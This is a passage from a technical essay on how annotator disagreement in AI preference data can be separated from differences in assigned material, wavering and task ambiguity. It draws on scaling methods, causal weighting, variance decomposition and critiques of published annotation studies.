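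A second dataset gave similar results. It linked 8,219 survey respondents to 629 elected officials through 17 shared items. Using the same item values for both groups reduced accuracy on the officials' shared votes from 88.4% to 82.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.6%.

The difference may arise because respondents make quick judgments from a few lines of text, while senators have staff, lobbyists and colleagues advising them. A senator may also see a bill that appears to be about the environment as a decision about which districts receive energy spending. The two groups are then deciding different things, even though the question is worded the same. Annotators who see identical responses under different instructions could differ in this way.

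These figures come from a preliminary draft dated February 2013. Lewis and Tausanovitch later presented *When Does Joint Scaling Allow For Direct Comparisons of Preferences?* at MIT, according to the Conference on Ideal Point Models' *Conference Program* (2015).

### Does the failure change the answer?

A statistical test on a large dataset can detect differences that are too small to matter. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, takes a more practical approach than Lewis and Tausanovitch. He agrees that the standard method can go wrong and offers a way to see how much the results depend on that method's assumptions.

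An analyst first fits the model to legislators and voters separately, then estimates each group's positions using the other group's item values. If these positions resemble the ones from the pooled model, assuming common item values has done little harm. Jessee applied this procedure to a 2008 survey that linked 32,800 respondents to members of Congress through eight shared items, and found that pooling worked fairly well there. A developer could do the same with two groups of annotators by fitting a reward model to each and checking whether the conclusions change when the groups swap models.

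Jessee's check gives one answer for all voters, but perhaps only some of them understand the items as legislators do. Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, reanalyzed the 2008 survey with a model that sorts voters into clusters, each with its own item values, without the analyst having to define the groups in advance. They concluded that 73% of the voters share item values with legislators.

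The 73% depends on a judgment about which clusters to combine. The model placed only 15,732 respondents, or 48%, in the legislators' own cluster. Shiraito and colleagues added two more clusters because their estimates of the items' sharpness correlated strongly with those of the legislators' cluster. The larger of the two contained a quarter of all respondents, and its correlation of 0.76 was based on only eight items, with a standard error of 0.27. Combining clusters is reasonable because this kind of model tends to split real groups into several pieces. But two common measures of fit also gave conflicting results about whether the data needed separate clusters at all. The evidence that some voters read the items differently is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how many do.

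### What a developer can infer from a failed anchor test

If two groups of annotators fail such a test, the developer has evidence that they respond differently to at least one anchor in a way that a common scale does not allow for. The test does not identify which anchor. Lewis and Tausanovitch plotted the values of every shared item for senators and respondents, and most items differed clearly between the two groups. But they warned readers not to conclude that any particular item was at fault, because making the plot required choosing one way to line up the two scales, and another choice would have changed all the differences.

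The developer can still report relative differences, for example that group 2 favors caution over accuracy more than group 1 does. Deleting the anchors with the largest apparent differences and treating the rest as neutral would be a mistake.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the groups read the anchors the same way either. Suppose every anchor pairs a cautious response with a blunt one, and the model includes a parameter for each group's overall leaning toward caution. If one group has misunderstood "helpful" to mean "safe", its log-odds of choosing the cautious response might rise by the same amount on every anchor. The group's estimated leaning would then include the whole effect of the misunderstanding, and the anchors would still pass the test.

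To tell a misreading from a difference in values, the developer needs information besides these choices, such as interviews with annotators or a second round of judgments on the anchors under clearer instructions.

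## Can random assignment or a statistical model replace shared comparisons?

Annotator D judged only medical questions and annotator E only political ones, so the data would be the same whether they agreed about everything or disagreed on every topic. Anchor comparisons can settle such cases, but they take up judging time, and groups may interpret them differently. A developer can instead assign comparisons at random, so that everyone's material is alike on average, or model how the material differs and correct for it.

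### Handing out comparisons at random

Annotators A and B from the first worked example, who share one rule about length, seemed to disagree because A received 90% technical prompts and B only 10%. If the developer draws every comparison at random from a pool that is half technical and half casual, both should pick the longer response at the same rate, halfway between their rates for technical and casual prompts:

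0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.544

With random assignment, no comparison needs a second judge. Nobody has to record the type of prompt or any other feature of the comparisons, or even suspect that it matters. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for this reason.

Even with random assignment, two annotators can receive different material by chance. With 20 comparisons each, the gap between A's rate and B's averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Chance differences in material alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points, and wavering alone about 13 (the variances add, not the standard deviations). The usual standard error covers both sources, so a significance test produces false positives at about the intended rate, which it did not do when A and B had different mixes of prompts.

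Groups are much easier to compare than individuals. If two groups of 200 people share A's rule and everyone judges 20 comparisons, the gap between the group averages has a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. If people within a group differ in their values, the analyst has to treat each group as a sample of 200 people rather than 4,000 choices, which makes the estimate less precise.

Random assignment can also show that members of a group differ, even when there is too little data on each person to tell who differs from whom. If everyone shared A's rule, the individual rates over 20 comparisons would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the actual figure is 15, stable differences between people must have a standard deviation of about 10 points, because variances add and 11² + 10² is close to 15².

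All of these are differences in average choices, and annotators who follow conflicting rules can have the same average. In a pool with 42% technical prompts, A and C would each pick the longer response half the time, even though they follow opposite rules. Recording the type of prompt would reveal the conflict, so records of the material are still useful under random assignment.

The assignment also has to stay random until the annotator picks a response. If some annotators skip medical questions more than others do, the comparisons they answer will differ again. Annotators who read different languages can't share one pool of comparisons unless someone translates it.

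### Assuming random assignment after the fact

Testing specialists use a technique called group anchoring when groups of test-takers have no questions in common. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* explains it for an exam with seven writing prompts, of which each candidate answers one. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be more able or may have had an easier prompt. If the organizers assigned the prompts at random, the candidates for each prompt should be about equally able on average. The analyst therefore sets the average ability of every group to the same value but lets individuals within a group differ. The analyst then treats any remaining gap between the groups as a difference in prompt difficulty.

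The software runs the same calculation whether or not anyone assigned the prompts at random. Analysts also use it when nobody did, and they are then assuming that the prompts were distributed as if at random. In Linacre's conference example, treating the two groups of people as equally able amounts to group anchoring.

Group anchoring fixes the average severity of each separate group of raters. Suppose raters 1 and 2 judged one set of students and have severities of −0.3 and 0.3 relative to their average. Raters 3 and 4 judged another set and have severities of −0.1 and 0.1 relative to theirs. If the second pair is really one unit stricter on average, rater 3 is 1.2 units stricter than rater 1, but the analysis gives a difference of 0.2.

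*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tests the technique with simulations and with real ratings of 75 high-school students' musical performances by 13 raters. The researchers compared estimates from various sparse designs with estimates from fully connected data. Estimates for students were generally about as good with group anchoring as with some real overlap, especially in larger samples. Estimates for raters were less stable, and the researchers caution that the technique may not be appropriate for evaluating rater severity.

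This is the wrong way round for a study of value disagreement, where the annotators take the place of the raters. Group anchoring is even worse for comparing groups of annotators, because it sets the average difference between them to zero before the analysis begins. Group anchoring can help a developer who wants to score responses and will assume that the groups have the same average standards.

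If organizers can still plan the ratings, it is better to have raters judge some of the same items. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that if most examinees can have only one rating, all raters should also score one common set of examinees.

Group anchoring has no justification when candidates choose their own prompts. In the Winsteps manual's example, weaker candidates might pick "My day at the zoo" and stronger ones "Einstein's theory of relativity". The manual's remedy relies on information from outside the ratings. For each prompt, the analyst picks consistently rated essays at regular intervals along the scale, and experts then match essays from different prompts that show the same ability. Experts can do this because they can read both essays and judge the writing. To match two groups of annotators, they would have to judge how each group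 would have responded to the other's comparisons, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

### The comparison as a treatment

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes reward modeling in terms of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under other circumstances. The comparison is the treatment and the choice is the outcome. Each annotator would make some choice on every comparison in the pool, but we see only their choices on the comparisons they received. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient did on one drug, but not how the patient would have done on another.

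To predict the unseen choices, an analyst needs two conditions in particular:

- There is no hidden common cause. After the analyst accounts for everything on record, nothing else influences both which comparisons an annotator sees and how the annotator chooses.
- There is overlap. Every kind of annotator has some chance of seeing every kind of comparison.

Randomly assigning comparisons from one pool satisfies both conditions by design. Prompts that annotators write themselves tend to violate both, because a person's values can influence the topic they write about as well as the response they choose, a problem known as confounding.

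Suppose half of all annotators like hedged replies and pick them 80% of the time on any topic, and the other half pick them 30% of the time on any topic. The first half write 90% of their prompts about medicine and 10% about politics, and the second half do the reverse. The share of hedged replies among all choices is then:

Medicine: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75

Politics: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.35

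People appear to want hedging on medicine and bluntness on politics, although nobody's attitude depends on the topic. If topics were assigned at random, the share would be 55% for both. The difference in values is real here, unlike the false disagreement between A and B, but it looks like a difference between topics. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would learn to hedge on medical questions for everyone.

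If the analyst knows who made each choice, the split between the two kinds of annotator is visible within each topic, because both kinds wrote some prompts about medicine and some about politics. If the first kind had written only about medicine and the second only about politics, knowing who made each choice would not help, because there would be no topic on which to compare them.

According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators for the Community Alignment dataset judged pre-specified prompts before writing their own. Their choice of topics can therefore distort only the later part of the data.

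### Overlap in features instead of texts

Annotators don't need to judge the same texts if their choices depend only on a few features of those texts. If only length, caution and broad topic matter, a long, cautious reply about vaccines can stand in for one about antibiotics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace overlap in texts with overlap in features. Each kind of annotator has to see every relevant combination of features, but the texts can differ.

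This is a much easier condition to meet, but features that usually occur together still cause trouble. Only comparisons that set length against caution can tell apart the earlier pair of annotators, who each cared about just one of the two. If each feature favors either response equally often and the correlation between the two features is ρ, the share of such comparisons is (1 − ρ)/2:

| Correlation between length and caution | Comparisons that set them against each other | Expected number among 20 |
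|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, if an annotator has made 20 comparisons, about one of those choices is relevant to the question, and that choice could be a mistake.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this harms a trained reward model. They made two features increasingly correlated in the training data and tested the model on data in which the features followed a different pattern. Its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Testing on data like the training data may not reveal such a loss, because a model that relies on the wrong feature still predicts well wherever the two features occur together.

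Developers can create the missing combinations. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) built pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. A reward model trained on these pairs was less biased toward length, and the language model trained with it wrote more concise answers. Similar pairs could distinguish an annotator who likes long answers from one who likes the information they usually contain.

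Another remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses a written reason to decide which features of a choice the model should learn from. If two annotators make the same choice, but one writes "it covers everything" and the other writes "it warns about the risks", their reasons distinguish the two choices. However, this method depends on people knowing and reporting why they chose, and a person who picks a response on a vague impression may make up a reason afterwards.

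### When values and prompt types coincide

The second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar is closer to the problem of D and E. Its data has two types of prompts, one meant for judging helpfulness and the other for judging harmlessness. Each annotator has one of two objectives, to favor the more helpful response or the more harmless one. The researchers varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from partial mixing to a complete match. They then looked at mismatched cases, in which an annotator with one objective judges responses to a prompt of the other type.

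They compared three model designs. The first is a plain reward model. The second has shared layers that process the text and a separate output for each objective. The third adds adversarial training, which pushes the shared layers to discard information that reveals the annotator's objective, so that the model doesn't treat the type of prompt as a substitute for the objective.

Partial mixing gives such designs data to learn from. If 10% of each group's comparisons are of the other type, 1,000 comparisons per group include 100 mismatched ones. A model can neglect so few because it can predict most choices correctly from the type of prompt alone. A separate output for each objective makes them easier to use, because the harmlessness output learns from the 100 helpfulness prompts that people with a harmlessness objective judged.

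When objective and prompt type coincided completely, accuracy on mismatched cases fell below 55%, only slightly better than guessing. The training data contained no mismatched cases, so the output for harmlessness was never trained on a helpfulness prompt. Adversarial training can't make up for the missing cases. If the prompt type perfectly reveals the objective, a model that discards all information about the objective must also discard the prompt type, even where it matters to the annotator. A better design can make better use of a small overlap, but it still needs some overlap to work with.

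### Weighting by assignment probabilities

If overlap exists but is uneven, an analyst can correct for the unevenness by weighting each choice by the inverse of the probability that the annotator would receive that kind of comparison. Choices on kinds of comparison that the annotator was unlikely to receive then count for more.

Among 100 comparisons, A picks the longer response in about 73.6 of 90 technical ones and 2.7 of 10 casual ones. The weighted rate is

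(73.6/0.9 + 2.7/0.1) / (90/0.9 + 10/0.1) = 0.54

The same calculation for B also gives 0.54, and the false disagreement disappears. But C, who received no technical prompts, remains a problem:

| Annotator | Raw rate of picking the longer response | Weighted rate | True rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 54% | 54% |
| B | 32% | 54% | 54% |
| C | 73% | 73% (casual prompts only) | 46% |

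C has no technical choices to weight, so the result covers only casual prompts. This makes C appear to like long answers more than A does, although C likes them less than A over an even mix of casual and technical prompts. Estimating the probabilities with a standard logistic regression may also hide the problem, because the model never returns a probability of exactly zero.

Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. Each of A's casual choices counts nine times as much as a technical one, so A's 100 comparisons are about as informative as 36 equally weighted ones. If 99% of A's prompts had been technical, the 100 comparisons would be about as informative as 4.

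The standard treatment of this method for recommendation systems is by Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*. People mostly rate films they expect to like, so their ratings are a poor sample of their opinions. If δ is the prediction error for one person and one film, and P is the probability of observing that rating, the weighted estimate of the average error is

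(1 / number of person–film pairs) × (sum of δ/P over the observed ratings)

On average this equals the true error over all pairs, provided that every P is above zero and correct. Schnabel and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted estimates on film data in which they knew every rating and revealed about 5% of them, mostly high ones. They used two flawed sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one, and the second gave five stars to equally many films that deserved four. The true average error was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better, while the weighted estimates matched the true values.

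They also tested the method on ratings from real people. The Yahoo dataset has over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users chose for themselves, and a separate test set in which 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller study, 290 people rated coats in a simulated online shop, and weighting reduced the error only from 1.202 to 1.093.

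The Yahoo result depended on a small amount of random assignment, because the researchers estimated the probabilities using 5% of the ratings of random songs, or about 2,700. For the coats, they estimated the probabilities from recorded traits of the shoppers and the coats. This assumes that no unrecorded trait affects both what people look at and what they like. The datasets differ in other ways, so the larger improvement on the Yahoo data may have other causes. But a random sample less than 1% the size of the self-chosen ratings was enough to estimate the probabilities without that assumption.

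Wrong probabilities bring back some of the bias. If A had a 10% chance of receiving a casual prompt but the analyst believes it was 20%, A's weighted rate comes out at 65% instead of 54%. But in the film experiments, weighting with estimated probabilities never did worse than no weighting, even when the estimates were poor.

Recent work applies these ideas to feedback from ordinary users of language models. *CausalRM* weights training examples by the probability that a user gives feedback on a response, and reports a 49.2% gain on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies actions such as copying an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to copy, and they seldom copy casual conversation even when they enjoy it. The model estimates the probability of liking and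 the probability of being inclined to copy together, and recovers the true preferences if the estimates are right.

The data alone may not show whether they are right. If 20% of users copy a certain kind of answer, perhaps 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it, or perhaps 40% like it and half of those copy it. Telling these apart requires an assumption about how the probability of liking an answer and the probability of copying a liked answer vary between answers. The tests of the method used simulated copying, so they don't show how well such an assumption holds for real users. Both methods also aim to recover overall preferences from unevenly collected feedback, so an analyst comparing annotators would need the probabilities for each annotator or group.

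### What a feature model takes on trust

Shared features can replace shared texts only if the list of features leaves out nothing important. A and B looked different because the model had a single weight, for length, and left out something that mattered. A longer list is less likely to have this problem but needs more data.

The features also have to mean the same thing to everyone. "Helpful" and "sensitive" are themselves judgments, unlike word count, which a program can measure. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that people often differ on them. Its 1,095 participants gave 5,475 ratings, with about three people rating each of 1,761 responses on several five-point scales. People who rated the same response gave it different scores 85.3% of the time overall, most often on helpfulness (86.2%) and least often on sensitivity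 (84.5%).

That figure counts any difference in ratings, even one between a 3 and a 4, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people perceive responses differently. Suppose three people see a response the same way, but their ratings vary independently, with each person giving it a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time. At least two of the three ratings would differ in 84% of cases, so random variation alone could produce nearly the whole figure. Repeated ratings by the same people would show how much of it comes from stable differences in perception.

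If annotators perceive a feature differently, a model can wrongly attribute this to a difference in values. Suppose two annotators care equally about caution, but one sees a short warning as cautious and the other sees it as a formality. If the model scores every response with a warning as cautious, the second annotator will seem to care less about caution.

Random assignment makes it less of a problem if the model leaves out some features. Pukdee and colleagues showed that when a model is too simple, its fitted weights are a compromise that depends on the mix of comparisons. If two groups are randomly assigned comparisons from the same pool and choose the same way, their fitted weights will differ only by chance, however poor the model is. A larger difference is therefore evidence that the groups choose differently.

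The model can still misidentify the cause of a real difference. Suppose one group cares about accuracy and the other doesn't, neither cares about length, and the longer responses in the pool are usually more accurate. A model that includes only length will correctly show that the groups differ, but the difference will look like a preference for long answers in the first group. A system personalized on that basis would give that group longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

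## How much of the disagreement found in annotation studies is real?

Annotation studies regularly find that people disagree about much of what they judge. In one preference dataset, four annotators split on 39% of comparisons. In a hate-speech dataset, three annotators did not agree on almost half of the posts. Such disagreement can come from differences in values or strictness, from annotators wavering, or from unclear tasks. Whether these causes can be separated depends mainly on which annotators judged which items, and how often.

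### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, a branch of testing research, treats each rating as a sum and splits the variance of the ratings accordingly:

rating = overall average + item + annotator + interaction + residual

The item part is large if everyone rates the same items higher, and the annotator part is large if some people rate everything higher than others do. The interaction is one person's stable opinion of one item, beyond what the other two parts predict. The residual is whatever would change if the same person rated the same item again.

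Suppose the variances of these four parts are 4, 2, 3 and 1. With plenty of data, different designs give an analyst different estimates:

| Design | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| Nested, items assigned at random | Annotators: 2. Items + interaction + residual: 8 |
| Nested, items not assigned at random | Annotators + differences between their sets of items: 3.5. Everything else: 6.5 |
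| Several annotators per item, new people for each item | Items: 4. Annotators + interaction + residual: 6 |
| Crossed, each item judged once by everyone | Items: 4. Annotators: 2. Interaction + residual: 4 |
| Crossed, each item judged twice by everyone | Items: 4. Annotators: 2. Interaction: 3. Residual: 1 |

The second row shows the case where 1.5 of the item variance comes from differences between the sets that different annotators received. The variance between annotators then appears to be 3.5 instead of 2, because the analyst mistakes differences between the sets for differences between the annotators. The same mistake made annotators A and B look different.

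In a crossed design, each annotator's strictness affects every item equally, so it cancels when we compare items. Averaging over five annotators reduces the leftover variance from 4 to 4/5, so the item averages have a variance of 4 + 4/5 = 4.8. The analyst can measure the leftover variance directly and subtract a fifth of it to recover the item variance of 4. But with only one judgment per person per item, the analyst can't split the leftover variance into its sources, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes about its own analysis.

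Having annotators judge the same item more than once matters more for comparisons than for ratings. When people choose between two responses shown in random order, the variation due to the annotator alone reflects little more than a habit of clicking on the left. Nearly all value disagreement is in the interaction between annotator and comparison, meaning how annotators differ on particular pairs, and only repeated judgments can separate this from annotators' inconsistency in their own choices.

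In the fully crossed study *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, differences in the annotators' general strictness accounted for 29% of the variance, their differing reactions to particular sentences for 23%, and the sentences themselves for 7%. The residual was 33%.

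The annotators' average ratings were 2.9, 4.4 and 3.3 out of 5. Much of this gap would disappear if they chose between two sets of emojis instead, because an annotator's leniency applies to both sets. But their tastes seem to have differed too. Each extra emoji raised one annotator's rating by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. These patterns held over hundreds of sentences, so they are unlikely to be due to inconsistent rating. Some of the remaining disagreement may also be stable, but this can't be checked because nobody rated the same emojis twice.

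Which model won also depended on the choice of annotators. In a standard test that treats only the sentences as a sample, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant. When Sadab and Sakhawat also treated the three annotators as a sample of possible annotators, none of the differences were significant. They calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, and that no number of extra sentences could make up for having only three.

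### Agreement statistics

Most studies summarize disagreement in one number. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if all annotators agree and about 0 if their answers agree no more than shuffled answers would. Cohen's kappa is a similar statistic for two annotators.

Agreement statistics depend on the items as well as the people. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and picks the better response 90% of the time on clear comparisons and 60% of the time on close ones. Two people then agree on 82% of clear comparisons and 52% of close ones. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, the disagreement expected by chance is 50%.

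| Group | Share of clear comparisons | Two members agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 76% | 0.52 |
| Second | 20% | 58% | 0.16 |

The second group looks deeply divided and the first fairly united, but their scores would be reversed if each had judged the other's comparisons. Comparing alphas between two vendors, languages or demographic groups is therefore misleading unless the groups judged the same items or random samples from the same pool.

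Another problem with the share of items without unanimous agreement is that it rises with the number of annotators. If everyone picks the better response 88% of the time, three people will split on 32% of comparisons, four on 40% and five on 47%.

Differences in strictness also affect some agreement statistics but not others. For one pair of annotators in the emoji study, the correlation between their ratings was 0.17, but alpha was −0.11, meaning less agreement than expected by chance. If one person gives higher ratings throughout, alpha is lower but correlation is unaffected.

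### Why annotators split on the same two responses

The best-known study of disagreement in preference data is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It covers two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

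They then read samples of these comparisons and classified the likely reasons. A comparison could have several:

| Likely reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

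Other splits, mostly in MultiPref, were about when and how a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes.

This conclusion is plausible but goes further than the study's design allows. The researchers inferred the reasons from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. If one response is much longer, length may well have influenced the choices, but that doesn't show that anyone has a lasting preference about length. The annotators also judged each comparison only once. As calculated above, four people with identical preferences who each choose the better response 88% of the time would split on about 40% of comparisons, close to MultiPref's rate.

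Wavering is less likely to explain the strongest splits, in which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These splits made up 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

When a prompt is underspecified, two annotators with the same tastes could choose different responses because they guessed differently about what the user wanted. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt.

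Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the effect of the task directly. They recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that students could interpret it for themselves.

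Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, but the students disagreed about different items. The sets of items with the largest disagreements in each format had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format and that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items.

With two annotators per item, however, we should expect a low overlap even if the format has no effect. Suppose a quarter of the items produce a large disagreement one time in three, in either format, and the rest do so 4% of the time. If the outcomes in the two formats are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is about 0.26. The items in this example differ greatly in ambiguity, but a single pair of judgments is too noisy to show it.

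The same data give some evidence about stable differences between people. When choosing between responses, two students gave the same answer (one response, the other or neither) 59% of the time, and a student's choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time. After correcting for chance, students agreed with themselves only somewhat more than with each other (a kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.40). We can't tell how much of a student's inconsistency was wavering and how much came from switching between ratings and choices.

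### Safety ratings in which everyone judged everything

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a dataset for which 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, leaving 104. Because every annotator judged the same conversations, any differences between groups can't come from having seen different ones.

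Groups of annotators differ widely in how they rate some individual conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible, but the gap is about two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce gaps that large in about four of 350 conversations.

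In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) divided the agreement within each group, across all the conversations, by the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that members share a perspective. They tested each ratio by shuffling the annotators' demographic labels. Age and gender alone had no significant effect. The ratio was 1.14 for Latine annotators, 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women. Only the result for White men, a group of nine people, remained significant after they corrected for the number of ratios tested.

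The ratio can also exceed 1 because one group answers more consistently than another, even when both have the same values. Suppose everyone shares one view of safety, but one group's answers correlate 0.5 with that view and another's only 0.4 because its members waver more. Agreement is then about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within the steadier group, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 within the other, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 between them. Dividing each group's internal agreement by the agreement between groups gives ratios of 1.25 for the steadier group and 0.80 for the other.

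The results for gender fit this pattern. Agreement was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between the two groups, which is close to the geometric mean of the first two figures (0.173). The ratios for race and ethnicity also fall on both sides of 1, so differences in consistency could at least partly explain them.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer evidence of regional differences in D3, a dataset in which about 4,300 people judged how offensive social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions judged every comment. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with other regions was at least 1 for all eight regions and significantly above 1 for six. If regions differed only in how consistently their annotators judged comments, some ratios would fall below 1. People from the same region therefore seem to share something, which could be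 values, strictness or a way of reading English.

But the regional effect is small compared with the disagreement within regions. In North America, for example, alpha was 0.14 among annotators from the region and 0.11 between them and everyone else. A reward model with one set of preferences per region would miss most of the disagreement.

Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with ratings of 990 other conversations and found that the phase of data collection was associated with the largest differences in ratings. Their model estimates that South Asian annotators would call a conversation safe 63% of the time in the first phase and 11% in the third. The researchers interpret the drop as greater sensitivity to the third phase's conversations. But the first phase recruited annotators in India and the United States, and the third only in the United States, so the two phases probably had mostly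 different South Asian annotators as well as different conversations, as in a nested design.

Nobody judged a conversation twice, even in the fully crossed part of the data, so annotators' stable opinions about particular conversations can't be separated from wavering. In Homan and colleagues' simplest model of the combined data, the annotator and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variance, and the other 41% mixes these opinions with wavering. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work. Their data may also understate real dissent, because unusually frequent disagreement with others was one of the signs used to identify unreliable annotators.

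### Thresholds for hate speech

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyzes HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, 950 posts had no unanimous label, and for 405 of them (43%) the annotators were divided only between hate speech and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that annotators have different thresholds for hate speech.

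The same pattern would appear if all annotators had the same threshold but wavered on posts close to it. "Offensive" is also the middle category, so a small change of mind in either direction leads to a different label. Annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts, compared with 51% of hate speech posts and 36% of normal posts.

The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, and some pairs highlighted identical words. This is good evidence against careless reading, but annotators who waver over a close case would also look at the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post can't distinguish different thresholds from noise.

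They also trained three models, which correctly predicted the majority label for about 80% of unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of posts on which annotators disagreed. Chance variation in the labels could produce this gap, so it doesn't show that the models ignore minority values. Suppose every annotator has a 60% chance of calling a certain kind of post hate speech. When annotators split two to one on such posts, the majority label is hate speech 60% of the time, so even a perfect model could predict at most 60% of those labels correctly.

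*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a larger hate-speech dataset, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments. The researchers applied the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity, to ratings by nine language models. They compared the result with a scale based on the human ratings.

The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. But the language models required more extreme content than people did to rate a comment as dehumanizing a group or calling for violence or genocide. They also used the answer options for these questions inconsistently. In a working scale, "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree", but the estimated thresholds for the question about violence were out of order. Alpha for that question was still 0.76.

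Raters can therefore agree often even when the scale is faulty, and they can disagree often just because the cases are close. The raters studied were language models, so these results don't show how much of the disagreement between people is real.

### Are dissenting annotators harder to predict?

Some models try to predict each annotator's answers instead of a single correct label. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error was higher by 2.5% of its largest possible value. The amount of data from an annotator made no significant difference.

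Lowmanstone and colleagues take this as evidence that the algorithms are biased toward people with popular opinions. If so, pluralistic reward models may fail the people they are meant to include. But the same result could occur if some annotators were given more contested texts. To measure an annotator's dissent, the researchers calculated the share of other annotators who gave a different rating to each text that person rated, then averaged those shares. In many datasets people rate different texts, and the analysis doesn't adjust for how contested each text is.

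Suppose all annotators are alike. Each says yes to 90% of clear texts and 50% of contested ones, and a perfect model predicts these probabilities.

| Annotator | Share of clear texts | Disagreement with others | Model's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 24% | 0.12 |
| Second | 20% | 44% | 0.22 |

The annotators differ only in which texts they rated, but the second looks like a dissenter whom the model works poorly for. Analysts could check for this by comparing each annotator's disagreement with the average for the same texts, or by repeating the analysis on datasets in which every annotator rated every text. The original interpretation may still be right, because a model trained on many people's answers will fit common opinions better than rare ones.

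### Signal or ambiguity?

Many researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, treat annotator disagreement mainly as a sign that people have different perspectives. Others emphasize unclear tasks and ambiguous material. Dsouza and Kovatchev, for example, emphasize the format of the task.

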